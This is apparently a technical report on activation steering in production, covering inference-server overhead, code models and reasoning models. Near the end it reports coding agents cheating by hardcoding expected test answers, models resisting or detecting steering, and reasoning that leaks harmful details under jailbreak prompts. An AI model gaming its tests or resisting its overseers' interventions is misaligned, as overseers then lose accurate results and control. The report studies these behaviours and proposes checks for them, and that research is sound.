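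Gupta and colleagues found that the output barely changes near each weekday, which is a reason for caution, at least when steering at early layers. Goodfire's examples are also limited to concepts with a known order and a one-word answer. Answer length has an order too, so the firm could average the activations for answers of about 60, 120, 180 and 240 words and check whether the four points lie on a line. If they do, steering along a curve offers no benefit. If they lie on a sharp curve, a vector computed from the shortest and longest answers would miss the activations typical of 120 words.

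### One server, many customers

A commercial service runs on an inference server, software that uses graphics processors (GPUs) efficiently by processing many requests at once. vLLM and SGLang are two leading open-source servers. The optimisations that make them fast also make it harder to intervene at a given point in the model's computation.

With continuous batching, the server merges requests as they arrive. If three customers currently need 12, 300 and 1 tokens processed, the server puts all 313 activations into one table and runs them through the layer together. Adding one vector to the whole table would steer all three customers. To give each customer their own setting, the software has to track which rows belong to whom:

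h′ᵢ = hᵢ + αₖvₖ

Here i is a row and k is the customer whose request it belongs to. The vectors take up little memory. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each needs about 8 kilobytes, so a thousand customers' vectors for one layer would fit in about 8 megabytes. The server may split a long prompt into chunks and process them at different times, so the software must track each token's position in its conversation.

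Tensor parallelism splits a model that is too large for one GPU across several. Each GPU holds a slice of the weights and computes part of each layer's output, and the server then adds the parts. Engineers add the steering vector after this sum, because adding it to the partial result on each of eight GPUs would count it eight times and turn a safe strength into a destructive one.

CUDA graphs are recordings of GPU operations that the server replays instead of issuing each operation again. This saves time mostly when the model is writing its answer. Because a recording has a fixed sequence of steps, it doesn't work well with code that steers only some of the time. One workaround is to record the step of adding the steering vector for every request, and use a vector of zeros for customers who need no steering.

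### Goodfire's work on a trillion-weight model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company's engineers dealt with these optimisations on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. To train an SAE on it, they needed activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which would have taken about a year to collect at 100 tokens per second.

The engineers modified SGLang to save activations without slowing the model down much. The software copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, and a separate process moves it to the computer's main memory. Another process sorts the mixed batches back into individual documents, compresses them and writes them to disk. Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten groups finished the job in six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

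The engineers read the residual stream after the server had combined the partial results from each GPU, so they did not have to collect those results themselves. They also chose not to support CUDA graphs. This was workable because they only needed prefill, the stage in which a model processes existing text and can handle many tokens in parallel. A chat service also has to decode, or write new tokens one at a time. Decoding is much slower per token and benefits more from CUDA graphs.

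Goodfire then trained the SAE and used its features to steer the model while it was reasoning. It built the steering on the same modified server but considered the implementation "out of scope" for the post. It doesn't report which layer or strengths it used, how it handled several users at once, or how fast the steered model generated text. The figure of 14,000 tokens per second is how quickly Goodfire could read activations, so a deployer can't use it to estimate the speed of steered answers.

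### How much steering slows a model down

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) provides more useful figures for serving. It describes an open-source system that adds steering to vLLM. The system wraps each model layer so that it can change the layer's output, and it can limit steering to chosen tokens, positions or stages of processing. A deployer can also combine several vectors and decide what happens when two of them apply to the same token.

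Xu and colleagues tested the system on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion weights, running on one Nvidia A6000 GPU. The table shows how many tokens the model produced per second. "Batch" means that vLLM processed many requests together, and the other columns are for one request at a time.

| Steering | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens | Single, up to 128 tokens | Single, up to 2,048 tokens |
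|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| One layer | 9,194 | 7,244 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| All layers | 8,991 | 7,074 | 53.3 | 56.8 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 8,307 | 6,854 | 44.4 | 52.3 |

Steering one layer with EasySteer reduced throughput by 4 to 10 per cent in batches and by 11 to 14 per cent for single requests. Xu and colleagues call the overhead minimal, which is fair for one vector on a busy server but less fair for a single short request with three vectors at every layer, where the speed fell by a third. With long answers in batches, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, both older steering tools.

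The addition takes very little computation compared with the billions of multiplications a model performs for each token, so most of the delay must come from interrupting vLLM's optimised code. The delay may be a smaller share of the total time on a larger model. Xu and colleagues used vectors of zeros so that steering would not change the length of the answers. Their benchmark therefore measures the delay alone and leaves out the shorter answers the firm is counting on. If steering one layer slows the assistant by 10 per cent but shortens its answers from 220 words to 120, customers still get complete answers sooner. The benchmark also did not include a batch in which different customers had different vectors.

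Steering through an SAE can take more computation than adding a plain vector because the software also has to run the encoder. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that it made generation 5 to 51 per cent slower, whereas a plain vector caused almost no slowdown. These measurements come from diffusion language models, which refine a text over many steps instead of writing it token by token, so the percentages may not apply to a chat model. An engineer who only wants to strengthen one feature by a fixed amount can avoid running the encoder by copying that feature's direction out of the SAE and adding it as an ordinary vector.

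### Long conversations and the key-value cache

Each new token draws on all the earlier ones through attention. For each earlier token, the server stores two vectors at each layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. The stored keys and values are called the key-value cache.

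If the firm steers at layer 14, the keys and values in the later layers come from steered activations. Each new token therefore receives the brevity vector directly and also some of its effect from every steered token before it. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) warn in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that small changes can build up in this way and become "oversteering".

Xenos and colleagues measured steering over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, keeping the cache throughout. They counted a reply as usable if it was fluent and expressed the chosen concept.

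| Method | Usable replies at the start | Usable replies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations across several layers | 52% | 37% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Xenos and colleagues' cleaned vector | 93% | 80% |

The ordinary vector often sent the model into repetition loops. The system prompt also became less effective, but the model stayed fluent when using it. The test covered only five concepts, all from AxBench, and the researchers tuned each steering method on the first turn. A strength that works for one question may therefore be too high for a long conversation, so the firm should choose its strength using complete support chats. Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations longer than 20 turns may need a strength that decreases over time.

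The cache also complicates switching steering off. Setting α to zero stops new additions, but the stored keys and values still contain the old ones. To return to the original model mid-conversation, the server has to discard the cache and reprocess the conversation without steering. Even then, the earlier short answers remain in the text and may encourage the model to keep answering briefly.

Steering can also limit prompt caching. The server can reuse its stored results for the firm's system prompt only if every customer's request would produce the same results. If it steers the prompt's tokens with a different vector for each customer, it must store a separate copy of the results for each vector. Steering only the tokens the model generates lets all customers share one copy.

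Belitsky and colleagues propose editing the cache itself. After the model has processed the prompt, their method adds one vector to the stored key and another to the stored value of a single token, at every layer:

K′ = K + aSₖ and V′ = V + bSᵥ

Sₖ and Sᵥ come from averaged contrasts, and a and b set their strengths. The software makes this change once and then generates the answer normally, so the method adds almost no delay and avoids the build-up that repeated additions can cause. The researchers used it to make six models with up to 8 billion weights reason step by step. It improved all six on a set of science questions when they always chose the most likely token, but slightly lowered the scores of two on maths word problems. The researchers did not test answer length. The firm could try the method with its existing examples, but would have to extract keys and values from them instead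 of using its layer 14 vector.

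## Steering code models

Small errors usually matter more in code than in a support answer, because a missing bracket stops a program from running. If the support firm's assistant gives customers commands to type into a router, the brevity vector that shortens the explanation may also cut part of a command. However, code is easier to check than prose, because a computer can compile a program, run it and compare the output with the right answer.

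A steering strength that does no visible harm in a chat can still ruin a program, because small disturbances add up over the program's length. Suppose that every token has to be right and that mistakes are independent. If a model gets each token right 99.9 per cent of the time, a 200-token program works 82 per cent of the time. If steering lowers the accuracy for each token to 99.5 per cent, that falls to 37 per cent. The effect is smaller in real code, since several tokens may be acceptable in the same place.

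Researchers have had more success steering the form of code than its quality. Form includes the programming language, the libraries (ready-made code that a program calls) and any constructs the program has to avoid. Quality means the program does what it should and is secure.

### Keeping regular expressions out of tests

In the best-known case, from December 2024, a company called Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Benchify did not want regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text, in these tests, but the model kept using them. The company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Its instructions were long, and when someone changed the prompt to stop the regular expressions, the model began to break other rules.

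The company Tilde Research tried SAE features instead. In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, using about nine hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. As the model writes, their software measures how active the regular-expression features are and shifts the activations along those features' directions by a corresponding amount. It calculates only the chosen features, which takes less computation than running the whole SAE.

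Tilde compared the features with directions from probes it had trained on examples collected for the purpose. The features did better and had fewer side effects. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote on the Alignment Forum that, if the result was true, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found-in-the-wild".

Marks thought someone skilled at generating examples could probably train a better probe, so he put the chance that Tilde had been unlucky with its probe data at about 30 per cent. He also guessed that larger models would follow long instructions well enough that the problem would disappear.

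Readers of his post suggested a simpler method, which is to search each finished test for regular expressions and regenerate any test that contains one. If one test in five contained a regular expression, this would take an average of 1.25 attempts per test. With ten rules, each broken independently in one test out of five, the average would rise to 9.3 attempts. At the time of the discussion, Tilde had not tried this baseline, and Benchify had not put the steered model into production.

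Sieve is only one case, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) note that more and more studies report problems with current SAEs. But the Sieve result is consistent with Goodfire's later experience at Rakuten, where good training data were also hard to get.

### Choosing a language or a library

Code models mostly write Python when a prompt doesn't specify a language, which is inconvenient for a laboratory whose simulations are in C++. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, measured how five models chose among four languages for scientific code. They then tried to push the models towards C++ by changing the feed-forward weight that was most active for the token "C++" or "CPP". This worked poorly across different prompt styles and model sizes, so a broad tendency such as the choice of language may not depend on any single part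 of the network.

Their second method, G-ACT, sorts the activation differences from individual prompts into a few clusters and derives a steering vector from each. A small probe at each layer then selects the vector to add. In the 3B version of Llama 3.2, the probes were on average 15 per cent more accurate than those of an earlier method, and 61.5 per cent more accurate in the first seven layers. These figures measure how well the probes classify activations, not how many more programs the model wrote in C++. In the 70B version of Llama 3.3, the signal was more spread out, but steering at key layers still improved the choice of programming language. The probes slow the model somewhat, so Sharma and Raman steer only some of the layers.

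A simpler method also works. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used difference in means on CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested five pairs:

- Python and C++, two languages
- PyTorch and TensorFlow, for machine learning
- NumPy and CuPy, for calculations on arrays of numbers
- Matplotlib and Seaborn, for charts
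- STL and Boost, for general programming in C++

For each pair of libraries, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts that called for one library, 100 that called for the other and 100 neutral ones. The prompts for Python and C++ came from 162 existing problems, and the researchers removed clues to the language to make neutral versions. They averaged the activations over the last few tokens of each prompt and subtracted one group's mean from the other's to get the steering vector. They used half the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to test the vector, so each result for a pair of libraries comes from about 50 neutral prompts.

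Without steering, all three models usually chose the common options and rarely used C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering almost completely determined the choice in CodeGemma. It also had a strong effect in Qwen, but was much better at producing common libraries than rare ones. In Llama, the effect was weaker and less consistent. Rarer libraries may be harder to steer towards because the models were trained on less code that uses them. If so, steering is least effective for the libraries that models rarely choose by default, which is where deployers most need it.

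Steering could also override the prompt. When a prompt asked for one library and the vector pushed towards the other, the model often used the vector's library, especially if it was a common one. A company that has standardised on PyTorch might welcome that, but a programmer who needs TensorFlow to match existing code would get a program that doesn't fit, and the model wouldn't explain why. A system prompt can include an exception for this programmer, whereas a constant vector applies to everyone unless the deployer adds a condition.

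Rahman and colleagues varied the steering strength from 1 to 4.5 for the two charting libraries in CodeGemma. Stronger steering made more programs use the target library, but beyond a moderate level the code became repetitive or incomplete. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged which library each program used. The researchers did not measure whether the programs worked, so a broken program could count as a success. They also did not compare steering with a prompt that asks for the desired library, which is what a deployer would try first.

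### Correcting predicted types

Guha had earlier worked on predicting missing types in code, a problem with a right answer. In Python and TypeScript, programmers can state the type of value a variable holds, such as text or a whole number, but don't have to. Companies including Dropbox, Slack and Airbnb have spent years adding these statements to old code by hand, so a model that could predict them would save a lot of work.

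Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied why two StarCoderBase models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, get types wrong. They found types in real GitHub code that a model predicted correctly, then made harmless edits to the code, such as renaming a variable, until the model got the type wrong. In one Python file, the model correctly predicted a dictionary, Python's structure for storing values under labels. After "config" was renamed to "__tmp0", it predicted "Repository", a type it had made up.

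The researchers recorded activations at the last token before the prediction for each pair of original and edited programs, then used the difference in means between the two sets to compute steering vectors. They added these vectors at five neighbouring layers and tested them on programs not used to build them, with random vectors as a baseline. The table shows the percentage of mistakes each kind of vector corrected in Python.

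| Edits that caused the mistake | 1B, steering | 1B, random | 7B, steering | 7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming types | 90 | 10 | 84 | 7 |
| Removing other type statements | 48 | 20 | 49 | 11 |
| Renaming variables | 24 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| All kinds of edit | 36 | 16 | 50 | 10 |

Steering corrected nearly all the mistakes caused by renamed types. For renamed variables in the smaller model, it corrected 24 per cent, little better than the 17 per cent corrected by a random vector. Any disturbance can occasionally change a model's wrong answer to the right one, even if it carries no information about types.

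For renamed types, fine-tuning the 1B model gave about the same accuracy as steering. Vectors built from TypeScript also worked on Python, where they corrected 85 per cent of the mistakes caused by renamed types, compared with 90 per cent for vectors built from Python. For all kinds of edit together, the TypeScript vectors corrected 27 per cent of mistakes and the Python vectors 36 per cent. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the edits stopped the model from recognising the task, and that the vector restored a way of predicting types that both languages share.

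However, the experiment included only predictions that the model had got wrong, so accuracy started at zero and steering could not lower it. A programming tool would also apply the vector to correct predictions, and the experiment did not measure how many of those would become wrong.

### Repairing programs and breaking them

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both how often steering fixed incorrect programs and how often it broke correct ones. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 short Python exercises and counted a program as correct only if it passed all three tests for its exercise. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and used public SAEs to find features that differed between exercises the model later solved and those it failed.

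The feature used for steering was in layer 16 and had the highest separation score, 0.221. This score is the share of solved exercises on which a feature is active minus the same share for failed exercises. Adding the feature sometimes led to a real repair. For example, when the model was asked to count how often each character appears in a text, it first wrote a function that returned zero for every character. With steering, it wrote a loop that counted them.

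Overall, steering repaired 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the right ones. These percentages correspond to 11 of 272 wrong programs and 17 of 116 right ones. The share of correct programs fell from 29.9 to 28.4 per cent.

A simple formula shows when such a trade is worthwhile:

change in the share correct = r(1 − p) − bp

- p is the share of programs that are correct without steering.
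- r is the share of wrong programs that steering repairs.
- b is the share of right programs that it breaks.

The change is positive only if p is below r / (r + b), which here is 21.6 per cent. If a better model solved 80 per cent of the exercises without steering, and r and b stayed the same, steering would lower that share by 11 percentage points. Tahimic and Cheng chose the strength that gave the most repairs, without counting the programs that steering broke, so a lower strength might have broken fewer.

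They suggest steering only when a second feature predicts an error. This feature flagged 98.5 per cent of the wrong programs, and 70.3 per cent of the programs it flagged were wrong, which gives an F1 score of 0.821. Flagging every program would have scored 0.824, because 70 per cent of all the programs were wrong. On these figures, the feature flagged about 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones, so steering only the flagged programs would hardly differ from steering them all.

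The same problem affects the paper's claim that the model represents errors better than correctness. The feature for correct programs scored only 0.504, but correct programs were much rarer, and calling every program correct would have scored 0.46. The feature beat this baseline by slightly more than the error feature beat the equivalent one.

Tests are a more reliable condition for steering than the alarm. A developer could run the unsteered program first and generate a steered version only if it fails. With Tahimic and Cheng's numbers, this would repair 11 programs and break none, raising the share of correct programs to 32.7 per cent. But a second attempt by the unsteered model would also repair some programs, so a developer would have to show that steering repairs more. The method also requires tests that the developer trusts, which many real tasks lack.

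What the steering feature represents is also uncertain. When the researchers removed its direction from the model's weights, 83.6 per cent of the correct programs failed, against 19 per cent for an unrelated feature. They conclude that the model needs this direction to generate correct code. But the altered model often wrote only comments or nothing, and turning the feature up mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comments. A direction that helps the model start writing code of any quality would produce the same results.

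Turning up the feature increased the share of attention on the test cases in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, while attention to the problem description fell. Tahimic and Cheng therefore advise developers to put concrete test examples in their prompts before they elaborate the description. Developers can follow this advice without steering, even if they use a closed model.

### Security

A program can pass every functional test and still be insecure, for example because it inserts a customer's text straight into a database command. Someone who steers a model towards secure code therefore needs to measure both whether the program still works and whether an attacker can exploit it. If they measured only whether it can be exploited, a model that left out the database feature would appear to have improved.

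SAEs contain features that look relevant to steering code models. In the Latent Space interview with Goodfire, one of the hosts described features Anthropic had found for malicious code and for errors in code. The error feature responded to mistakes in programs but not to ordinary typos. Myra Deng said Goodfire had found many of the same features in Llama models.

A feature that recognises malicious code may have little influence on what the model writes, because Arad and colleagues found a difference between input and output features. Turning it down might also make a model worse at finding vulnerabilities, since a model that reviews code has to represent the flaws it is looking for. A deployer would need to test how changing the feature affects both writing and reviewing code before using it in a programming tool.

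### What companies want from steered code models

The other host, Shawn Wang, called interpretability for code "an abnormally important field". He recalled a joke from the time of Anthropic's early SAE research that the company would simply turn the "bad code" vector down and the "good code" vector up. He thought the joke was funny because people sensed that steering had limits.

Deng said Goodfire was looking for partners who customise language models or are trying to advance code or reasoning models, but the company's staff gave no figures for demand. The demand she described was for fine-tuning open-weight models and training them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. She said many people wanted to do this for production use, but non-experts found it hard to get the behaviour they wanted.

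Deng thought that going beyond style would take "breakthroughs in learning algorithms", and that larger models would help but not be enough. Her colleague Mark Bissell called steering perhaps the coarsest view of what full control over a model's concepts would look like. The studies of code support this. A vector can reliably change which library a model uses, a choice among options it already knows, but Tahimic and Cheng's feature could not make a weak model solve more exercises.

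### Coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and looks at the results, often over many steps. Its commands to software tools must follow an exact format, so a single malformed command can make a steered agent fail a task even if its code is good.

Goodfire's demonstration with Kimi K2 comes closest to this kind of work. The slang feature changed the style of the agent's chain of thought as well as its answers, and the agent kept using its tools. Bissell also mentioned features that affect which programming languages the model uses. Goodfire emphasises that it can steer a coding model's reasoning in real time, but it has not reported how many bugs the agent finds with and without steering, so the effect on the agent's success rate is unclear.

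The experiments on libraries, types and correctness all used single, short pieces of code, so their results may not carry over to a task that takes hours. Xenos and colleagues found that an ordinary steering vector produced far fewer usable replies after 20 turns of conversation, and an agent's task can easily take more turns than that. A deployer should run complete tasks with and without steering and compare how many the agent finishes, how many steps it takes and how many of its commands fail.

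A coding agent can cheat by making its tests pass without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. In 2026 Anthropic reported that steering a Claude model's internal representations of emotions changed how often it cheated on coding tasks. A company that steers its coding agent to sound calmer or more eager may therefore also change how often the agent cheats. The company can check for this by hiding some tests from the agent and seeing whether the gap between visible and hidden test results grows when steering is on.

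## Steering reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, and the chain is often much longer than the answer. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 4,526 tokens per problem for a small reasoning model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Any mistake that steering causes near the start can affect thousands of later tokens. But the model also has more chances to correct the mistake, because reasoning models often check their own work.

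The reasoning and the answer may also respond differently to the same vector. Suppose the support firm moves its assistant to a reasoning model that writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning (an invented figure) before each 220-word answer. Cutting 100 words from the answer would save about 130 of nearly 1,800 tokens. If the firm added its brevity vector at every token, it might also cut short the reasoning that finds the router's fault. The firm could avoid this by steering only after the reasoning ends, since serving software such as EasySteer can limit steering to chosen positions.

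### Vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

Reasoning models show some behaviours more often than ordinary chat models do, such as abandoning one approach for another (backtracking) or expressing doubt about a step. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that control these behaviours. They used three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights. DeepSeek made these by distillation, fine-tuning smaller models on reasoning written by its larger R1 model.

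The researchers collected reasoning on 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to probability problems, and had GPT-4o label each passage with the habit it showed. The steering vector for backtracking is a difference in means:

v = mean(h in backtracking passages) − mean(h in all the reasoning)

The first average includes the token just before each passage, where the model is about to change course. To choose a layer, the researchers estimated how much adding v there would change the model's next-token predictions. They computed the gradient of that change with respect to the activations and took its dot product with v, which is much faster than running the steered model for every layer. The best layers were in the middle of the network or somewhat later. The researchers avoided early layers where the vectors closely matched individual tokens, because steering there would probably make particular words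 more likely instead of encouraging a habit.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made the model backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often than it did without steering, and subtracting them made it do so less often. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty overlapped moderately, so a deployer who steers a model to sound less hesitant may also make it less likely to change a failing approach.

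Venhoff and colleagues did not measure whether the steered models answered correctly. They stopped each response at 1,000 tokens, so the experiment shows little about steering late in a long chain of reasoning. They also did not compare the vectors with an instruction such as "consider at least two approaches", so a prompt may work just as well.

The direction for backtracking may exist before a model learns to reason at length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a backtracking vector from a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, and added it to the reasoning model made from that base model, which then backtracked more. Multiplying the vector by the matrix that produces the logits did not yield words such as "wait", so the vector was not simply promoting them. Vectors from later layers promoted such words but were less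 effective for steering.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

If a base model already contains directions for reasoning habits, adding them at the right moments might make it reason well. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running a base model alongside the reasoning model made from it.

The base model writes the text. Whenever the two models prefer different next tokens, a small SAE reads the reasoning model's activations and picks one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The software then adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, with a strength set by a small trained network. The researchers had trained these vectors to make the base model predict the token that the reasoning model preferred. They measured how much of the gap in accuracy this combination closed:

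recovery = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table compares three reasoning models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, R1-Distill by distillation, and QwQ by training on examples of reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Reasoning model | Test | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Recovery |
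|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1-Distill | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | GSM8K | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |
| QwQ | MATH-500 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Recovery averaged about 76 per cent for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for the four distilled ones, across several model sizes and three maths tests. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that recovery may also be low for distilled models because the method finds poor vectors for those models.

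In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model worse than it was without steering. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. The vectors' directions therefore matter, but much of the help still comes from using the reasoning model to choose where to steer and towards which kind of step. Because the reasoning model has to run throughout, a deployer would get better answers at lower cost by using it alone. The base model had the same prompt with and without steering, so the prompt didn't cause the gain, but the researchers didn't test whether a better prompt would also have closed part of the gap.

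### Shortening the chain of thought

Deployers have reason to shorten long reasoning because it costs money and makes customers wait. SEAL shortens it by making the model less likely to recheck its work or switch to another approach. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers had more of these steps than right answers to problems of the same rated difficulty. The extra steps may not have caused the mistakes, since a model that is stuck will also try more approaches.

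To build the vector, the researchers ran a model on 1,000 training problems and split its reasoning at each blank line. Steps beginning with "Wait" or containing phrases such as "let me check" counted as reflection, those beginning with "Alternatively" or mentioning "another approach" counted as transition, and the rest counted as execution. The vector is again a difference in means:

S = mean(h for execution) − mean(h for reflection and transition)

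SEAL adds S only at the blank lines between steps, so it changes far fewer tokens than ordinary steering. This should limit the build-up that Belitsky and colleagues warn about.

The best-known result is a rise in accuracy on MATH-500 from 67 to 78 per cent for the distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, with output 30 per cent shorter on average. That test used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely token. When Chen and colleagues had the model sample tokens instead, as is usual, it scored 79.9 per cent without steering, more than the steered model had scored with greedy decoding. Steering then added only 1.7 points. Greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop of rechecking, and much of the original gain may have come from breaking such loops.

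The table gives the results with random sampling, averaged over three runs. Each cell shows accuracy and the average number of tokens. LiveCodeBench is a set of 400 Python problems. The word penalty is a simpler method that lowers the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

| Model and test | Unchanged | Word penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH-500 | 79.9%, 4,021 | 80.3%, 3,218 | 81.6%, 2,976 |
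| R1-Distill 7B, MATH-500 | 89.7%, 3,334 | 90.3%, 2,831 | 91.3%, 2,695 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 91.1%, 3,650 | 92.1%, 3,150 | 92.5%, 3,160 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 29.6%, 7,639 | 28.2%, 6,755 | 32.2%, 6,468 |
| R1-Distill 7B, LiveCodeBench | 49.7%, 6,609 | 53.8%, 5,895 | 56.3%, 5,871 |
| QwQ-32B, LiveCodeBench | 76.2%, 5,610 | 81.5%, 5,169 | 82.8%, 4,959 |

SEAL used 11 to 26 per cent fewer tokens without lowering accuracy in any of these six tests. The accuracy gains on MATH-500 are only seven to nine problems, so they could be partly chance. The gains on code are larger and came from a vector built from maths problems. With greedy decoding, this vector did better on code than one built from coding problems, perhaps because the maths problems were more varied.

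The word penalty did almost as well as SEAL on the largest model, and it doesn't require access to the activations. But a model can still express the same idea in other words. Chen and colleagues found that reworded rechecks became more common under the penalty, whereas steering reduced them.

They did not compare SEAL with a prompt asking for brief reasoning, or with a token limit after which the model must answer. A limit could be a strong alternative, because wrong answers tend to have the longest chains of reasoning, and cutting those off may reduce accuracy only slightly. Venhoff and colleagues also mention a later method, Budget Guidance, which adjusts token probabilities to meet a target length. The deployer can set this target directly in tokens, whereas finding the steering strength that produces a given length takes trial and error.

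At higher steering strengths, SEAL removed more reflection and transition steps, but this did not always improve accuracy. With greedy decoding, SEAL slightly lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's score on the harder MATH-500 problems, from 86.6 to 85.5 per cent. Weakening execution steps instead in the 7B model lowered its overall score from 85.8 to 65 per cent.

On 50 problems, SEAL cut the 7B model's average response time from 94.6 to 63.5 seconds. Chen and colleagues measured this with an ordinary research library, so a server optimised for many customers may gain less. In the firm's hypothetical case, a 20 per cent cut in reasoning would save 300 tokens per request, more than twice the saving from shortening the answer by 100 words. The firm should first try a shorter reasoning limit, or turn reasoning off for simple questions if its model allows it.

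### Changing what the reasoning looks like

Goodfire tested steering on much larger reasoning models. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, published in April 2025, describes SAEs that Goodfire trained on the full 671-billion-weight R1 model. Some features corresponded to reasoning habits such as backtracking, and Venhoff and colleagues note that these features can be used for steering.

Goodfire found that R1 responded to steering in two unexpected ways. Steering worked properly only after the model had written its stock opening, which restates the user's request, and was less effective when applied from the first token of the reasoning. When Goodfire turned some features up too far, R1 returned to its normal behaviour, whereas most models produce gibberish. A deployer who tests only a weak and a very strong setting could therefore wrongly conclude that a feature has no effect.

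In its slang demonstration with Kimi K2, Goodfire changed the chain of thought as well as the answer. It could turn features up or down while the model was reasoning, though Mark Bissell told Latent Space to expect a delay of perhaps 15 seconds before the slang appeared.

Goodfire presents this as an advantage over prompting, which it says generally changes a model's outputs but not its reasoning. Goodfire gives no measurements to support the claim. The model writes its reasoning after reading the prompt, so an instruction can influence the reasoning as well as the answer, although the reasoning may follow it less closely. A fair test would ask the unsteered model to use slang in both its reasoning and its answer, and compare how much appears in each. The demonstration had no such baseline. One of the Latent Space hosts said the production use of real-time editing was still to be determined.

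The style of the reasoning matters to the support firm only if customers can see it. The concision feature that Goodfire found in Kimi K2 would be more useful, but Goodfire has not published how many tokens it saves or whether the answers remain correct.

### When a model resists or detects steering

R1's return to normal behaviour resembles the self-correction that McKenzie and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B, which they call endogenous steering resistance. Smaller models corrected themselves less often. Telling the model to monitor itself made it restart more often, so a system prompt asking for careful checking could counteract a steering vector.

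Llama 3.3 70B is not a specialised reasoning model. A model that has learned to write "wait" and reconsider may correct itself more often, though the experiments did not test that. Steering that suppresses such steps, as SEAL does, might reduce the model's resistance to a second vector. It might also stop the model from recovering when that vector causes a mistake.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) tested whether a model can report that someone has altered its activations. Researchers told Claude models that they might inject a thought, added a vector for a concept, and asked whether the models noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The models had been told what to look for, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a model would notice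 steering in ordinary use. A model that notices a vector will not necessarily resist it.

Average reasoning length can hide cases where the model resists steering. In a hypothetical test, steering shortens the reasoning from 1,500 to 900 tokens in 80 per cent of conversations, but in the other 20 per cent the model keeps restarting and writes 2,400 tokens. The average is 1,200 tokens, which looks like a consistent reduction of a fifth. The firm should look at the distribution of lengths, check whether the effect fades between the beginning and end of the reasoning, and search the text for remarks about sudden changes of subject.

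### Safety in the reasoning and in the answer

A reasoning model can refuse a dangerous request in its answer after working out the dangerous details in its chain of thought. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this a leak. They call the reverse, harmless-looking reasoning followed by a harmful answer, an escape. To measure both, they gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each from seven public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two language models scored the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, and a score of 4 or more on any principle counted as unsafe.

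In all 15 models, the reasoning was on average less safe than the answer, but by at most 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Leaks occurred in 0.02 to 3.05 per cent of cases and escapes in 0.03 to 1.69 per cent. These shares are small, but they could add up to many conversations in a busy service that shows or stores its models' reasoning.

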